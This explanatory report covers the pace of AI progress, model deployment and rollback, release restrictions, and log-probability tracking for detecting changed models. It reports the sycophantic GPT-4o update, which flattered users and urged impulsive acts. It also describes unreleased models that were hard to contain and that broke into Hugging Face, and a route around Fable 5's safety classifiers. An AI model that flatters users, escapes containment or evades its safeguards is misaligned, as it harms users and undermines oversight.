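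New weights usually make a bigger difference than a new scaffold. In one simple scaffold, the score on a standard programming test rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Opus 4.5 scored between 76.8% and 80.9% in different scaffolds, including Anthropic's own. A new scaffold can raise a model's scores on the same chips, mostly by less than ten points and occasionally by far more, but the gain is rarely as large as that from a new generation of model. These experiments compare one working scaffold with another, though. Without any scaffold, the model couldn't attempt most of the tasks, and Davidson and colleagues point out that a compute-equivalent gain means little in that case.

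### New abilities and old ones

Some of these changes only bring out an ability that the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an already reachable behaviour more likely from training that widens the range of behaviours a model can reach. Reinforcement learning and imitation of good examples can each do both. A thorough enough test for dangerous abilities could find one that is hidden in the model, but not one that later training will add.

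Scaffolding can sometimes add to a model's abilities, not just bring out the ones it already has. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to do alone what a model of the same size did with a scaffold, and the trained models still did worse. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap. The paper also includes a proof that a scaffold running a search procedure can solve problems that a model with only short reasoning cannot, if an unproven assumption in complexity theory holds.

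*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that scaffolds can also alter which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. In Vats and Golev's experiment, the scaffolds OpenCode and OpenHands had identical overall success rates with both models. But OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts to write a program from scratch, against 38% for OpenCode, though there were only eight such tasks. The same instruction text can also suit one model and not another. On a small customer-service test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), adding solved examples gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 its joint-best result and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 its second-worst of four.

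Gains on tests may not carry over to real work. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, the kind of task where reasoning training works best. OpenAI reportedly found almost no improvement in personal writing when it moved from GPT-4o to an early version of o1. METR's results might instead understate how useful a specialised scaffold is at work, because the model works alone in METR's tasks, whereas people who use Claude Code often check on it and correct it.

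The choice of test can also hide a large gap between models. V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 89.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version that requires more expert knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%.

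## How much of AI's progress comes from better methods rather than more chips?

Up to about 2023, extra chips contributed more to AI's progress than better methods did. The balance has probably moved towards methods since, and at Anthropic they seem to explain most of a recent acceleration. The split matters for oversight because chips take years to make and install, whereas a researcher can carry a new method in their head. But developers find better methods largely by running experiments on chips, so their contributions are hard to separate.

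### Effective compute

Researchers often combine chips and methods in a single number called effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, the number of calculations a training run uses. A is the efficiency of the methods relative to those of a base year. If A is 3, training a model of a given quality takes a third as many calculations as it would with the base year's methods.

Suppose that in one year a developer quadruples its compute and makes its methods three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share. Log 3 divided by log 12 is 0.44, so better methods account for 44% of that year's progress.

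C excludes the chips an AI company uses for experiments and for running finished models. Some writers define effective compute differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it means the amount of research that AI models can do on a given stock of chips.

### Reaching the same score with less compute

To estimate A, researchers choose a score on a test and compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach it. If 2021 methods needed eight units and 2023 methods needed one, A rose eightfold in 24 months, so the compute required halved every eight months. Models rarely get exactly the same score, so researchers fit a curve relating compute to score and let the curve shift over time.

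Epoch AI's main historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text for testing how well a model predicts the next word. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years or so, gives about 1.4 times a year. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more to performance over those years than better methods did.

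The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Because the gains compound, this range is much wider than it looks. Over eleven years, halving every eight months multiplies efficiency by about 90,000, while halving every 14 months multiplies it by roughly 700 and halving every 5 months by roughly 90 million. The estimate covers only the main training run, so it misses post-training and scaffolding, whose gains on particular tasks can equal those from using several times the training compute.

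The answer also depends on the scale of the experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports tests of a series of improvements at a very small scale, comparable to training with 10^15 calculations, which one modern AI chip can do in about a second. Together, they made training only about 7.9 times as efficient as with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. At 10^16 calculations the gain might be about 20-fold, still less than the improvement in chips.

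At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, accounts for 72% of the gain from better methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. If methods had improved 1,000-fold in total, the Transformer would account for a factor of about 145 and everything else for a factor of about 7. Most of the remainder came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. "Halving every eight months" is therefore an average over long periods of slow progress and a few jumps, and it's a poor guide to any particular year.

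These results also mean that the gain from methods (A) partly depends on compute (C). If the figures for 10^15 and 10^16 calculations are comparable, the gain from methods is about 2.5 times as large with ten times the compute, so effective compute rises about 25-fold instead of tenfold. In that case, a government that limited a developer's chips would also reduce what the developer gained from its methods.

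### The capability index after reasoning models

More recent estimates mostly measure overall progress, not A itself. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score among models without reasoning training rose about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The top score among reasoning models has risen about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024.

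Epoch AI fitted one straight line to 10 models without reasoning and another to 13 with it, using only models that set a record when they came out. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower line, for models without reasoning, stops there, and nobody knows how far such models would have got by now. In data up to 1 September 2026, the record was still the 162.5 points that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored in June, although the trend line for reasoning models had reached about 165 by the end of August. The shortfall might reflect a slight slowdown, or just a gap before the autumn's releases, including GPT-6.

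The index measures only results, so it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips. The timing of the faster trend suggests that a better method contributed, since the first reasoning models probably needed little extra training compute. But part of the speedup comes from using more compute later, in post-training and in generating each answer.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

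A developer needs researchers to think of better methods, and it needs chips to test them. If better researchers, including AI ones, need fewer experiments, methods could improve quickly with a fixed number of chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In a standard formula, research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and K is experimental compute. The table shows how adding labour affects research output when compute stays the same.

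| σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | At most 2 times |
| Close to 0 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. Their alternative model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the best models, and it puts σ close to 0, meaning that labour can barely replace compute. They warn that their data were limited and that they had to construct their measures of research compute and wages. Their results don't settle the dispute, but they narrow it to whether researchers can learn what works in a huge training run from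 much smaller ones.

Small experiments seem able to show that an idea is promising, but not how large its benefit is. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, reported training its main model in 3.5 days on eight chips, and the results were good enough for the rest of the field to adopt the design. But small experiments understate the Transformer's advantage, which suggests that researchers with few chips can overlook a major improvement.

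Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are relatively optimistic that more research effort can make up for limited chips. They argue that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a model of such a loop on a fixed stock of chips. In this model, better software lets the same chips do more research and lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. But the model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so it can't rule out that a lack of chips would stop the loop.

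*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training, and for running AI researchers. Relieving one shortage may leave progress limited by another.

Better methods also help pay for chips. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute. He reports that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

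### TasteVal: getting more from each experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much experimental compute AI models can save by choosing experiments well. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, on topics such as choosing training text and fine-tuning. The model they were testing proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that needs 20 chip-hours to match the expert's 40-hour result has a compute multiplier of 2.

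Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0), so the models now reach an expert's result much sooner than they used to. But the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

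The tasks suit AI models partly because each one comes with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the human experts still had the score. Forty hours on one chip is also far less than the 7.4 million chip-hours of PaLM's main training run, so TasteVal can't answer the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

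However, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's, and spending more on the model might well improve its results. In a related test, Opus 5.0 used its chip about 1.4 times as efficiently when it had to keep thinking between experiments, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either, so the result is at least as much evidence about 40-hour projects as about AI. The models had one clear weakness compared with the best experts. Those experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

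### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far about a real company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

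METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

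When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

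METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

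Suppose methods normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must improve m times as fast as before, where (1 − s) + m × s = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s. If methods normally supply half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast, and if they supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She assumes labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour. To produce a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast,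 and more like 10 times by now because the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast, which is close to her figure, though self-reports are weak evidence. She thinks the gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this overstates AI's contribution. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, methods advance three times as fast, and the extra chips account for 45% of the gain. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half and concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating research compute. METR's finding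 doesn't refute him, because it is about chips used for training, not for experiments.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. According to Cotra, it includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate that progress has roughly doubled has public support, but the 80% figure therefore rests mostly on METR's judgement.

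METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How methods spread between developers

Some of the most valuable methods spread through published papers. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and in 2022 researchers at its subsidiary DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Together, these two methods account for most of the measured gains in training efficiency, and any rival with enough chips could use them at no charge.

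Rivals can also learn from a product that an approach works, even when its developer keeps the method secret. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, Google had one out by the next day, and Anthropic followed on 24 February. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, above o1-preview's 135.8 but below the full o1's 142.7. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on its training, so a method for training such models was public just over four months after o1-preview's release. Rivals were probably already working on similar ideas, so a method they did not expect might take longer to copy.

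Companies can also train their own models on answers from a rival's product, much as Orca was trained on explanations from larger models.

People take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaffe and Sherburn's 24 experts had recently worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Employees can't legally take a company's code or weights, but it's much harder to stop them from remembering which ideas failed, and that knowledge saves a new employer a lot of experiments.

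Secrecy slows all of this down. Anthropic's redactions show that it thinks even a description of its research process could help competitors. The need for chips also slows it, since some methods deliver their full benefit only at large scale, and a developer that copies a method still needs compute to adapt it to its own models.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the combined delay. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored about the same as a model OpenAI had released eight months before. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, or about two months of progress at the current pace. The delay also reflects differences in chips and money, so the methods probably spread faster than these figures suggest.

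## How does a new or updated model reach its users, and how fast?

A finished model is a file of weights, so delivering it starts with copying that file to the data centres that will run it. Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a trillion weights, according to Epoch AI. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is about one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, so copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes.

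A provider needs to copy the model's file to many machines, but each machine that has the file can pass it on. If every transfer takes 13 minutes and the number of copies doubles each time, the model reaches 1,024 machines after ten rounds, in a little over two hours. Large data centres have faster links than this example assumes, so the real time is probably shorter. When a rollout takes a day, most of that time is spent on something other than copying.

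### Moving users to the new model

The provider keeps the old model running while it loads the new one onto some of its machines. Software sends each request to one of the two models, and engineers raise the new model's share in steps. At each step they watch for errors, slow answers and complaints. If the new model does badly, they can roll back, which means sending the requests to the old model again, because the provider still has the old weights.

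Providers often try a new model on a small share of users first. In an A/B test, everyone else keeps the old model, and the provider compares the two groups' ratings and habits. OpenAI runs such a test after its own checks and before the full launch.

The launch can also be gradual. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, customers could use it once the rollout reached their accounts, according to *Catatan rilis* (2026), the Indonesian edition of OpenAI's release notes. A shortage of chips to run the new model can slow the rollout.

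### Aliases and dated snapshots

Some model names in an API are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. Others are dated snapshots, which always refer to the same version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the news site TestingCatalog reported that the names included the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest and the snapshot gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. A program that requests the alias can get different weights from one month to the next, while one that requests the snapshot should keep getting the same weights until OpenAI withdraws them.

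For a business that builds on an API, an alias brings improvements without any work, but instructions carefully tuned for one version may work worse on the next. A snapshot avoids unexpected changes, but the business has to test new versions and switch to them by hand.

The date in a snapshot's name isn't always its release date. Epoch AI lists claude-opus-4-5-20251101 as released on 24 November 2025, 23 days after the date in its name. Anthropic may have settled on the weights by 1 November and spent the time until release on testing and preparation.

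People who use a chat app have less control. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, six months after launching it, and existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), which tracks changes to the app.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

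Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user) in check. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably pushed the model further in that direction. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

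OpenAI's tests before launch missed the new version's sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the measurements and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

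After the one-day rollout ended on Friday 25 April, OpenAI spent two days monitoring use of the model and feedback on it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took around 24 hours, far longer than copying a model requires, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

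OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update, and it explained too little about the changes in its release notes. Users therefore had to detect the change from the model's answers, which is hard. The company has since promised to explain even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The company is unusually frank there about its mistakes, but outsiders can't check the account against its internal data.

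### How often the leading models change

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model every few weeks or months in 2026. The table leaves out most of their cheaper and more specialised models.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | |
| 16 April | | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | |
| 28 May | | Claude Opus 4.8 |
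| 9 June | | Claude Fable 5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| 1 September | | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | |

The dates up to June come from Epoch AI's data, and the July date comes from OpenAI's release notes. The two September launches came two days apart (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026; Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for ordinary use (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026).

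Starting from GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI replaced its most capable general model five times in 341 days (not counting the programming model GPT-5.3 Codex), or about once every ten weeks. The two updates to Fable 5 came after gaps of twelve and ten weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a shorter interval, with models leading Epoch AI's capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. The news site credits the figure to Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch AI. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Lee counted 17 changes of leader after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. If his count ran to about June 2026, a period of roughly 120 weeks, the leader changed every seven weeks on average, which is consistent with the median.

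New leaders are often ahead by only a tiny margin, though. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, and Epoch AI scored them at 155.85 and 155.55, with uncertainty ranges about ten points wide. Revised data can also reverse a ranking. Fable 5 at first scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, but by September Epoch AI had raised its score to a record 162.5. The seven-week median is decent evidence that several developers are very close together, but much weaker evidence that abilities improve substantially every seven weeks.

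### What holds a release back

Anthropic chose to delay the public release of one model and was later ordered to withdraw it. In spring 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider use. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before launch (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

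On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. By then, Fable 5 had been "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

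The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic objected that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, though it has an interest in saying so. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and on 30 June the government lifted the order. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after 19 days.

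*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, while the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. One government's order had in effect removed a product from users everywhere within about a day. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

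Fable 5 also behaved a little differently when it returned under the same name. The new classifier flags harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic notifies the user and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who had chosen a fixed version in June could therefore have received an answer from a different model in July.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, then began rolling it out to paying ChatGPT users on 9 July. Chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that he didn't think the process was optimal. By then the United States also had a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with an advanced model before trusted partners get it.

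OpenAI restricted what the public version of GPT-6 Astra will do, as well as when it was released. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but that the public version refuses to do this and OpenAI plans to loosen the restriction gradually. Users may therefore be able to do more with Astra over time without any new weights.

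These delays range from a few days to nearly three months, which is short compared with the 20 months that Boeing and its regulators needed for the 737 MAX. But 19 days is much longer than the hours it takes to copy a model.

### Use inside the developer before release

A developer's staff can start using a model as soon as it works, so a model can have effects well before its release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her report draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should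 stop training new ones.

Mills relies heavily on unnamed people, who may be more worried than their colleagues. Some of the evidence that models can have effects before launch is public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

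It's harder to say how far ahead the internal models are. Forlini reports that 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An earlier, unreleased research version of Claude had taken 11 days. That suggests a public model can overtake an older internal one, at least in speed, although the two attempts may have used different numbers of agents. These results don't show how Fable 5.2 compares with whatever Anthropic was using internally in November.

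Outsiders sometimes test a model before launch. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. But the developer usually decides who gets this access and when. A supervisor who started work on the release date would miss the period when only the developer's staff had the model, and that period may be getting longer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold models back, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

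### Spreading an error and taking it back

Ordinary software can spread a mistake even faster than an AI provider can. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. The update crashed Windows on the machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, but more than eight million devices had crashed by then, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Stack reports over 8.5 million, which would be an average of about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes.

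The update contained data about what suspicious behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike was less careful with data than with program code. New versions of the program went to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters before general release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data updates had no such stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in an automatic checker let the faulty file through. The company had also relied on a stress test from March and on the success of earlier updates of the same type. AI providers could easily make the same mistake if they test new weights for weeks but treat a change to the model's standing instructions as minor.

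Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't loaded it yet. Many of the others kept crashing before they could download a correction, so somebody had to repair them by hand. The error had spread in 78 minutes, but the repair took up to ten days. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

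OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update about as quickly as it had released it, because the weights were on its own computers and users didn't have to install anything. The suspension of Fable 5 also depended on this advantage of central serving.

OpenAI was slower to notice its mistake, however. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, whereas flattery can look like good service. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose N people use a product, the provider moves them to a faulty version at a steady rate over *a* days, leaves everyone on it for *d* days, and moves them back over *b* days. The total exposure in user-days is

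E = N × (a/2 + d + b/2)

For GPT-4o, *a* and *b* were each about one day and *d* was about three, so E was about 4N. This overstates the harm, because the new instructions began to help on Sunday night. Halving both the rollout and rollback times would have saved only half a day of exposure per user, while noticing the problem a day earlier would have saved a full day.

Releasing to a small group first reduces exposure much more. If a provider gives a faulty version to 1% of users for three days and then withdraws it, the exposure is 0.03N, less than a hundredth of the exposure from the GPT-4o update. CrowdStrike has promised to release its data updates to a small group of machines first. That should work for crashes, but a staged release catches only the faults that show up in what the provider measures. OpenAI also tried its update on a small group first, but it was measuring whether people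 were pleased, and those users liked the update.

A rollback also can't undo what happened while the update was live. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it couldn't reverse any impulsive decisions the flattering version had encouraged. The problem is worse for AI agents that act on their own, since one that breaks into another company's computers may copy data or change files before anyone switches it off.

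## Can outsiders tell when a model behind an online service has changed?

Outsiders can often tell that a model behind an API has changed, for a few dollars a year or less, but they can rarely tell what changed or whether it matters. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to such changes by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in its code.

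GPT-4's drop on the prime number test came partly from a change in how it answered. The researchers had told it to think step by step, but while the March version wrote 638 characters on average, the June version wrote about four, usually just "yes" or "no". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. They added 500 numbers that weren't and found that the March version called almost everything prime while the June version called almost everything composite, so in their view both versions were guessing.

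The researchers later added composite numbers to their own test, and the March version still scored 84%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of randomly chosen composites are even. The March version may therefore have recognised the easy cases. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a worse score on one prompt doesn't show that a model has lost an ability.

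The study compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI's API offered as separate snapshots, so it also doesn't show a silent update, meaning a change the provider doesn't tell users about. Popular accounts often miss this. tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade Trap* (2026) describes a study that found differences "across the same version identifier" months apart, and adds that 91% of language models in commercial use drift measurably within 90 days. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, likewise tells customers that most of the components behind a model's name change regularly. Testing such claims requires sending requests to the same name repeatedly.

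### Tracking log probabilities

Repeating an ordinary benchmark is too expensive a way to detect changes in a model. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model every hour for about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

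The method uses the probabilities that a model computes for every possible next fragment of text before it picks one. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them, as logarithms. (A probability of 1 becomes 0, and a probability of one half becomes about −0.69.) Fine-tuning a model changes most of its weights slightly, so these numbers usually move even when the model's answer stays the same.

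The test has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one fragment of output with its log probabilities, and repeat this several times. The numbers vary a little between identical requests, partly because the provider's chips process each request in a batch with other people's.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each fragment's log probability within each group of replies, and take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. The mean of these differences over all the fragments is the statistic S.
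4. Mix all the replies together, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

The fourth step is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which replies came first, so shuffled groups should often differ as much as the real ones do. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

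Suppose an auditor sends three requests on Monday and three on Tuesday, and the API returns log probabilities for only two fragments, A and B.

| | Fragment A | Fragment B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's replies | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 |
| Tuesday's replies | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.85, −0.90, −0.95 |
| Difference between averages | 0.20 | 0.30 |

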